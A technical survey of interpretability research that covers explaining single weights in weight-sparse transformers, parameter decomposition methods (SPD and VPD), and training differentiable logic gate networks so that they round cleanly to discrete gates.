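If sparse training has produced meaningful connections, a person should be able to describe what an individual weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on ordinary text rather than chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

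They scored each rule by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it either only where the rule applied or only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, this recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply reduces the increase to 0.0008, this recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

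The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

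The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of explainable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. Testing the rules matters because even in dense models, the method found apparently good rules for more than a tenth of the weights (first column), but few of those rules still worked on new text.

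Weights in sparse models also tend to have larger individual effects, which are easier to measure, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights passed the strictest test.

They conclude that most parameters in these models have an explanation, but that includes all the weights that are exactly zero. Among the nonzero weights, at least 85% failed the strictest test. Some of these may still have a clear purpose that the rules could not express, because each rule was a short Python function that mostly used one token or its neighbors. Such a function cannot easily detect, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. Pass rates also differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the four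 models stayed the same.

The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, but they can still add detail to an explanation of a neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules show that different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects numbers" would leave out.

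## Parameter decomposition: a penalty sharpened during training

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that few individual weights in a dense model have a purpose that a person can state. Parameter decomposition looks for better units without changing the trained model. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input.

Each simple matrix, called a part here, is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Given an activation vector a, the part outputs (v · a)u, so it responds to the direction v and adds to the output along u. If a is perpendicular to v, the part outputs zero and the model is not using it. There can be more parts than the original matrix has rows or columns.

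Many sets of parts add up to the same matrix. For instance, the two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of two parts that lie along any pair of perpendicular directions. An early method chose among such sets with top-k, which kept a fixed number of parts per input. Each part took up as much memory as the whole network, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the method worked only for a very narrow range of settings. They replaced it with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), SPD is more practical because it uses rank-one parts and replaces top-k with a learned estimate of each part's importance. VPD, the adversarial method that Bushnaq and colleagues developed at the company Goodfire in 2026, builds on SPD.

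### Importance values and random masks

Each part has an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. At 1, the part must stay fully in place. At 0, removing any amount of it should leave the model's output unchanged. Training tests this by multiplying the part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.65. The computer rebuilds the weight matrices from the masked parts, runs the model and compares its predictions with the original's.

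In circuit discovery, the trained gate is usually the mask itself. Here g is only the lower limit of a random mask, so a part with zero importance may be almost absent on one pass and almost fully present on the next. Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why this is needed. Suppose the decomposition had a separate part for every training text, and each part reproduced the model's output on its own text, with importance 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the importances were the masks, this lookup table would score perfectly. Random masks also switch on parts made for other texts, which ruins the output.

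The random masks also help training because even a part with zero importance almost always has a nonzero mask, so it still receives a gradient. Under top-k, the unselected parts received no gradient.

### The leaky hard sigmoid

SPD estimates the importances with an additional tiny network for each part, which takes only v · a as input, while VPD uses one additional transformer that takes activations from every layer and position. Both end in a hard sigmoid, which outputs 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. Unlike an ordinary sigmoid, it can output exact zeros and ones, but its slope is zero for inputs below 0 or above 1.

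Both methods therefore add a small leak. For the sparsity penalty, they give the function a slope of 0.01 above 1, so the penalty can still lower an input of 3. For the masks, they put the leak below 0. SPD uses an actual slope there, so an input of −2 gives an importance of −0.02. VPD outputs exactly 0 there, but uses a straight-through estimator that passes back 1% of the gradient only when this would raise the input.

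This detail affected which structure training found. In one toy network, SPD split a matrix into 50 parts at a suitable penalty strength but into roughly 100 when the penalty was too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this extra splitting largely disappears with the straight-through version. The developers' announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, calls the original behavior a "math bug" caused by negative importances.

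### What the loss rewards

VPD's loss has five terms.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | How far the predictions move from the original's when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, with r chosen to do the most damage |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all parts |
| Frequency | An extra cost for parts that are important at many positions |
| Leftover | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts |

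SPD has no adversarial or frequency term, but adds a version of random reconstruction that masks one matrix at a time. VPD also treats the leftover as a part with zero importance, so the masks can remove it.

The frequency term encourages splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs. If the values of gᵖ for a part add up to s over a batch, the term is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). This expression equals 25.4 for one part with importance 1 at eight positions, but totals 18.6 for two parts that each have importance 1 at four positions. The importance term is 8 in both cases.

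The objective favors parts that are unnecessary at many positions. In the comments on the announcement, one of the developers acknowledges that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. VPD can still find a single mechanism that is almost always active. For example, two parts, important at 97% and nearly 100% of positions, account for much of one layer's attention to the preceding word.

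### Lowering p from 2 to 0.4

VPD steadily lowers the exponent *p* in the importance penalty from 2.0 to 0.4 throughout training. A smaller *p* brings the penalty closer to L0, but in the 2025 experiments a larger *p*, such as 2, was much easier to optimize. The *p*-annealing used for autoencoders is similar but starts at 1.

The table shows how the same total importance costs different amounts when training divides it differently.

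| Importances | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two parts at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |
| Four parts at 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.30 |

The penalty favors spreading importance across parts early in training and concentrating it later. The switch happens when p reaches 1, at step 250,000 of 400,000. At p = 2, the penalty pulls an importance of 0.9 toward zero nine times as hard as an importance of 0.1, whereas at p = 0.4 it pulls the smaller value 3.7 times as hard as the larger one.

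However, the table overstates the benefit of sharing, which lowers the penalty only when the model can tolerate losing some of each part. Suppose the model needs a part in full, and training splits it into two equal halves with importance 0.5 each. Both masks can then fall to 0.5, leaving only half of the original part. To guarantee the full output, both halves need importance 1, which gives a total penalty of 2 at any p. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey use this argument to explain why a p above 1 works here although it would fail in an autoencoder, where several latents can each supply a fraction of the same direction.

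### Whether the early preference leaves a trace

A simplified case shows how the early penalty could affect the final selection. Suppose the error from masking a part grows with the square of the amount removed. Averaged over masks between g and 1, this error is proportional to (1 − g)². If c is the average error at g = 0, measured in units of the penalty strength, training minimizes

c(1 − g)² + gᵖ.

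The table gives the best importance at each p, and the importance that training reaches by following the minimum as p falls.

| c | Best at p = 2 | Best at p = 1 | Best at p = 0.4 | Reached by lowering p to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With c = 0.9, training keeps a part that fully minimizing the final objective would remove. At p = 0.4, the objective is 0.95 where training ends and 0.90 at zero, but a barrier between the two points keeps training from reaching zero. This happens only for c between about 0.7 and 0.95, so in this example the schedule affects only borderline parts. A real decomposition has thousands of interacting parts, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

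There is no direct evidence on the effect of the schedule, because none of the runs that Bushnaq and colleagues list changes it. They recommend keeping it fixed and adjusting the penalty's strength instead. The toy models from 2025 provide a little indirect evidence, because SPD trained on them with a constant p of 1 or 2. One of these models passes 40 features through 10 dimensions, and its true parts are the columns of its weight matrix. With p = 2 throughout, SPD recovered the columns with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the correct ones. The earlier top-k method had made them about 10% too short. Recovery can therefore be nearly exact even with a penalty that favors sharing, at least when each feature is either clearly present or absent.

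Another toy model computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD found 100 parts in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function. In the matrix leading out, it found 50 parts that act together on every input, whereas the top-k method had found about 100 separate ones. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the difference to a poor choice of k, but acknowledge that they had not known the right answer for this matrix in advance. The two methods also differ in more than how they select parts. In versions of the model with two or three layers, SPD's results depended on the random seed.

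Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on a language model with five seeds and matched each part to its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the u vectors and 0.52 for the v vectors, up from about 0.13 before training. For whole parts, it was 0.28, up from 0.01. The similarity is lower for whole parts because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their u and v vectors.

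They made the same comparison for transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer with sparse latents. Transcoders trained, like VPD, to match the model's final predictions scored 0.35–0.44. Those trained to match each layer's output scored 0.61–0.81, so the training objective strongly affects agreement. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. All five VPD runs used the same schedule for p, so comparing them cannot reveal a bias that the schedule introduces in every run. Because the runs differed so much, a fair comparison of schedules would also need several seeds per schedule.

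### Results on a small language model

The main test used a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 parts had nonzero importance at each position, about 2% of those in use. The table shows the model's prediction loss under different masks, with the leftover removed.

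| Masks | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts fully present | 2.72 |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 |
| 1 if g is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 |
| 1 if g is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 |
| Equal to g | 2.99 |
| 1 if g is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 |

Most of the increase in loss comes from removing the parts with zero importance, and little comes from rounding. Compared with using g itself as the mask, rounding at 0.5 raises the loss by 0.03, and rounding every nonzero importance up to 1 lowers it by 0.05. Random masks leave the zero-importance parts partly in place and give a lower loss, so these parts together still contribute something. The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is substantial, since the original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

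Bushnaq and colleagues could have made the rounded versions almost perfect by adding those versions' losses to the training objective. They chose not to, because training could then lower those losses, and so shrink the discretization gap, without capturing any more of the original computation.

They also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above), whereas transcoders used nearly all their available latents. This is good evidence that VPD does not keep producing narrower parts when more are available. A second test is less convincing. Only 2.7% of the parts in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents for one type of transcoder. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and VPD parts from separate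 runs often have no match that close.

### Adversarial masks

Because random masks can miss the most damaging combinations, VPD also trains against an adversary that adjusts the values of r. The adversary takes three steps for each training step and carries its values over to the next batch. A control run without the adversary had a much higher loss when r was small, that is, when the masks removed most of each unimportant part. According to the announcement, this result casts doubt on subnetworks found by most other methods, which don't use an adversary.

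For the final evaluation, the adversary started from scratch and had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The divergence was 0.24 under random masks applied to only some of the matrices at a time.

| Adversary's steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

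A long enough search can therefore wreck the model by removing only what VPD has marked as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because even a good decomposition would fail a test for it. A network can store more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits it isn't using still add small amounts of noise. Suppose 50 unused circuits each add +0.01 to an output and another 50 each add −0.01, so the noise cancels. Removing only the negative ones leaves an error of +0.5. Passing the test would require marking all 100 circuits as important, which would make the description much longer and add little insight.

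They suggest asking instead which removals people will make. Someone who deletes the parts used for biology is unlikely to hit a combination that amplifies the noise on an unrelated text. But they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, and they expect VPD can become considerably more robust. The evaluation used the same masks for 128 texts, so noise peculiar to a single text probably does not explain the failures at 160 steps.

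### Larger models

The first results from larger models are poor. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained VPD on one matrix from each of three models, again lowering p from 2 to 0.4. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four excerpts in which a part was active and one from a different part, then asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

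| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's own output | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Their method selects parts with BatchTopK and ties each one to a feature of the model's activations. It has no annealed penalty, but it also lacks VPD's random and adversarial masks, so the comparison does not show whether annealing causes the problem.

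Tuning could explain some of the gap. Cao and colleagues found that VPD's penalty was often too weak or too strong. They started from the same penalty strength for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues list that strength among the settings that need the most adjustment. However, Cao and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they adjusted the strength automatically during training, and when they ignored importances below 0.1. In the original four-layer model, that cutoff had made VPD's parts about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder latents.

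## Logic gate networks: soft mixtures of gates made discrete

Once trained, a logic gate network is fully discrete, unlike the networks that parameter decomposition describes, which still compute with continuous numbers. Every neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and applies one logic gate to them. Two binary inputs have four combinations, and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (which outputs 1 when the inputs differ), the constants 0 and 1, and pass-through gates, which copy or negate one input and ignore the other.

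The main attraction of logic gate networks is their speed. The networks in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2022) classified over a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

### A mixture of all 16 gates

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) explains that logic gate networks are hard to train with gradient descent because each gate is a discrete function of its inputs and the choice of gate is also discrete. Petersen and colleagues replace both with smooth relaxations.

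Logic gate networks first treat each gate's inputs a and b as independent probabilities and replace its output with the probability that it equals 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, these give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5.

Second, each neuron has 16 trainable scores, one for each gate. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the neuron outputs the weighted average of the 16 gates' outputs. With a weight of 0.7 on AND and 0.3 on OR, the same inputs give 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

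The wiring between neurons is random and never changes. The last layer has one group of neurons for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s. With 384,000 gates, the rounded network classified 98.5% of handwritten digits correctly. Rounding lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points because most neurons had converged to one gate. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, a network with 5.12 million gates reached 62.1% accuracy.

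### Rounding to the wrong gate

The gate with the largest weight is not always the one the soft neuron most resembles. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron with a weight of 0.4 on the gate that copies A, 0.3 on the gate that copies B and 0.3 on OR.

| A, B | Soft neuron | Copy A | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
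| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft outputs are closer to OR (a total difference of 0.7) than to "copy A" (0.9), but rounding selects "copy A".

This happens because the soft neuron has 16 weights, but four numbers, the outputs in the second column, fully determine its behavior. Many sets of weights therefore describe the same neuron. For instance, weights of 0.6 on OR, 0.3 on AND and 0.1 on "copy A" give exactly the same outputs, but rounding them would pick OR. The choice of gate therefore depends on how training happened to divide the weight among overlapping gates.

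Rüttgers and colleagues instead train the four outputs directly:

output = (1 − a)(1 − b)ω₀₀ + (1 − a)b ω₀₁ + a(1 − b)ω₁₀ + ab ω₁₁.

Each ω is between 0 and 1, and rounding sets it to whichever is nearer. In the example, the ω values 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 round to 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is the truth table of OR, the gate closest to the soft neuron. Rounding this way minimizes each neuron's rounding error separately, which does not guarantee the lowest loss for the whole network.

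The 16 weights also weaken the gradient. Every gate has a negation with the opposite derivative, so when the starting weights are random, the derivatives largely cancel. In a 40-layer network, the gradient shrank to about 10⁻³⁴. With an ordinary random start, the four-number version still shrank it to 10⁻¹⁶, so Rüttgers and colleagues also start every neuron close to "copy A", which passes gradients back almost unchanged. They take this idea from *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*.

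They compared the two versions on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, starting both near "copy A". In an 80-layer network, the four-number version took 26,000 training steps to match the best accuracy of the 16-weight version, which took 222,000. In a convolutional network with five times the usual depth, the four-number version's accuracy after rounding was more than 1.3 times that of the 16-weight version. Before rounding, the two were only a few points apart, so most of that advantage came from a smaller discretization gap. Because the two versions also train differently, one could isolate the effect of the rounding rule by training with 16 weights and then rounding each neuron to its nearest gate.

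### Gumbel noise and the curvature explanation

In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) keep the 16 weights but add random noise to the scores during training. Each gate's score gets its own Gumbel noise, −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a gate has the highest noisy score is then equal to its softmax weight. The neuron in the rounding example would pick "copy A" on 40% of passes and B and OR on 30% each.

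Their main method is a straight-through estimator. The forward pass runs only the gate with the highest noisy score, and the backward pass sends the gradient through a softmax over the noisy scores at temperature τ.

They explain the benefit through the curvature of the loss. Gumbel noise has a variance of π²/6, and averaging a second-order approximation of the loss over the noise gives

average loss ≈ loss without noise + (π²/12τ²) × (sum of the second derivatives).

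Training with noise thus penalizes sharp curvature and favors wide basins, where rounding should do less damage. In line with this, the measured sum of second derivatives fell as τ decreased. But the formula comes from an expansion in powers of 1/τ, which is accurate when τ is large. At τ = 0.1, where the formula predicts strong smoothing, the omitted terms could be larger than the one it keeps.

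The main test used 12 layers of 256,000 neurons on CIFAR-10. Compared with the original soft mixture, the noisy straight-through version

- reduced the discretization gap by 98%;
- reached the original version's best accuracy 4.5 times as fast;
- reduced the share of unused neurons from 49.8% to zero.

A neuron counts as "unused" here if its weights were still spread over the gates about as evenly as in an untrained neuron. The original network was still improving when training reached its 48-hour limit, so some of its gap and some of its unused neurons may be due to unfinished training. The gap is also narrower on easier data. In a smaller soft network, rounding lowered test accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 0.2 on handwritten digits.

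Yousefi and colleagues found that the noise without the straight-through step, so that neurons still mixed gates, gave a smaller gap than in the original network. Adding the straight-through step reduced the gap further but slowed convergence somewhat.

### Selection and computation gaps

In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) argues that using one gate at a time during training is what matters, and that the noise is incidental. Kim divides the accuracy lost to rounding into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture of gates with a single gate. The computation gap comes from then evaluating that gate on binary values instead of probabilities. If the network's inputs are already 0 or 1, single gates output only 0 or 1, so the computation gap is zero.

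A mixture of gates can reduce the training loss by outputting values between 0 and 1. If the best output for a neuron is 0.6, a mixture can produce it, but a single gate with binary inputs can output only 0 or 1. A network that uses one gate at a time has to learn gates that work individually.

Kim tested mixtures and single gates, each with and without Gumbel noise, in six-layer networks with binary inputs. The first two numeric columns give the selection gap on handwritten digits at τ = 2, in percentage points. The last column gives the range of accuracy on CIFAR-10 as τ varied from 0.05 to 2.

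| Forward pass | Gap at the end | Largest gap in training | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.6 | 24 | 50.7–58.2% |
| Mixture with noise | 2.1 | 40 | 52.6–58.0% |
| Single gate | 0 | 0 | 50.9–58.1% |
| Single gate with noise | 0.0 | 1.1 | 18.9–58.4% |

On the digits, noise widened the mixture's gap, which is evidence against the curvature explanation. Kim adds that the formula assumes a soft forward pass, which the straight-through version lacks. On CIFAR-10, however, the mixture's largest gap was 3.5 points with noise and 9 without it, which agrees with Yousefi and colleagues' result on the same images. The effect of noise on mixtures therefore seems to depend on the task.

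The single-gate network with noise failed at low temperatures. Kim attributes this to nearly all the gradient going to whichever gate the noise picked, which reinforces poor early choices. Yousefi and colleagues still reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.05, so the failure must depend on other settings. Kim's remedy, CAGE, starts with a high backward temperature and lowers it as the neurons become more confident. It kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 57.6% and 58.6% at every setting.

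However, removing the gap did not produce a better network. At their best temperatures, all four methods had accuracies within half a point of one another. The single-gate network without noise had no selection gap at any temperature, yet its accuracy varied by seven points depending on the temperature.

### Choosing gates by their effect on the loss

That variation illustrates Gerlach's point that a network can lose nothing in rounding and still have the wrong gates.

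Gerlach also proves that the discretization gap can be large even when every neuron is confident in its choice. In a simplified version of the proof, 100 neurons each choose between the constants 0 and 1, and the ideal total output is 10. A soft network can reach 10 exactly by giving the constant 1 a weight of 0.1 in every neuron. Rounding then sets every neuron to 0, so the total drops to 0, even though a discrete network with ten 1s would output exactly 10. With 1,000 neurons, the soft network can reach 10 with each neuron 99% confident in the constant 0, and rounding still reduces the total to 0.

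To judge a gate by its effect on the task, Gerlach estimates how much the loss would change if one neuron used only that gate:

score = average of (derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output) × (gate's output − soft output).

For example, if the derivative is −0.2, the soft output is 0.7, and OR outputs 1, then the predicted change is −0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.06. Ordinary training already computes the derivative, so the score takes little extra computation.

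Picking the gate with the lowest score proved unreliable. In the convolutional layers of two network designs, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual change in loss ranged from −0.63 to 0.45 for the lowest-scoring gates, compared with 0.58 to 0.99 for the gates with the largest weights. The score is a linear estimate of the change in loss, so it is accurate only for small changes. The lowest-scoring gates typically moved a neuron's output by about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest-weight gates moved it by about 0.002. Restricting the choice to gates that caused small changes seemed to help, but the benefit disappeared on separate data.

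Gerlach's method, TaskFreeze, therefore still selects the gate with the largest weight and uses the score only to decide when to make that choice permanent. It checks the score every 1,000 steps and freezes the neuron once a running average has been negative three times in a row. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after rounding. Compact and TreeLogicNet are convolutional designs, each with a small (S) and a medium (M) version.

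| Method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round after training | 64.6 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| CAGE | 63.3 | 68.2 | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Freeze all gates at once, partway through | 66.4 | 69.3 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| TaskFreeze | 66.3 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 71.3 |

TaskFreeze gained about one to two points over rounding at the end, but freezing every gate at once did about as well. Gerlach suggests that the gain comes from exposing the network to discrete gates during training, and that the exact schedule matters less. Finding better gates than the largest-weight ones remains an open problem. The best discrete network is unknown, so nobody can tell how much accuracy better gates would add.

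### Which gates training favors

Petersen and colleagues counted the gates in a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained as a soft mixture. The first layer had relatively many AND and OR gates and their negations. The middle layers had more pass-through gates. In the last layer, XOR and its negation were the most common. Constants and implications (such as "if A then B") were rare.

The training method changes these proportions. In Kim's experiments, XOR and its negation made up about 11% of gates when training used single gates without noise, and 6–8% with the other methods, which favored pass-through gates. One possible reason is that XOR can't transmit one input when the other is uncertain. If b is 0.5, a + b − 2ab equals 0.5 whatever a is, while a pass-through gate still transmits a. Soft mixtures often produce such in-between values, and noise makes a neuron's inputs similarly unreliable.

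However, the 11% could also mean that many neurons kept the gate they started with, since two gates out of 16 would make up 12.5% of a random selection. The same doubt applies to evidence based on how evenly the gates are spread, because random starting scores also produce an even spread. Yousefi and colleagues found a more even spread with noise than without it in all but the last layer. Shah and colleagues found the most even spread with separate forward and backward temperatures, and took this as a sign of effective exploration.

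The starting point can bias the choice of gate more directly. Starting near "copy A" gives that gate 91% of the weight before training begins, and according to Yousefi and colleagues, convolutional networks that start this way end up with mostly pass-through gates. This is useful because engineers can delete a pass-through gate by connecting its input directly to the next neuron. Rüttgers and colleagues also tried starting neurons near AND or OR. With 4 or 20 layers, accuracy after rounding was similar to that of the "copy A" start, but at 80 layers the AND/OR start led to a clear discretization gap. If the two starts lead to different final gates, then at moderate depth the initialization determines which of several about equally accurate circuits training produces.

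Counts of gate types cannot settle this, because two networks can have the same proportion of each type but different gates in every position. Researchers could test it more directly in logic gate networks by giving two training methods the same random wiring and starting scores, then checking whether each neuron ends up with the same gate.

### Discrete or interpretable

A trained logic gate network is itself the circuit, so it avoids the risk in circuit discovery that the circuit misrepresents a separate model. Each gate's function is known exactly, and engineers can build the same circuit in hardware.

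How hard it is to understand the whole network depends mainly on its size. On MONK-3, a test with 17 binary inputs and some wrong labels, Petersen and colleagues reached 97.7% accuracy with 72 gates, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary neural network. A person could plausibly trace 72 gates, but even their small digit classifier has 48,000, and each class score is the number of gates in a large group that output 1.

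The random wiring makes the larger networks even harder to read. A first-layer gate might compute "this pixel is bright and that one is dark" for two unrelated pixels, only because both happened to be connected to it. Weight-sparse transformers also have few connections per neuron, but those connections are selected during training. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes some later logic networks that learn both their connections and the thresholds that turn continuous inputs into 0s and 1s. A gate in such a network could combine two conditions, such as "age above 50" and "blood pressure above 140", because they are useful together.
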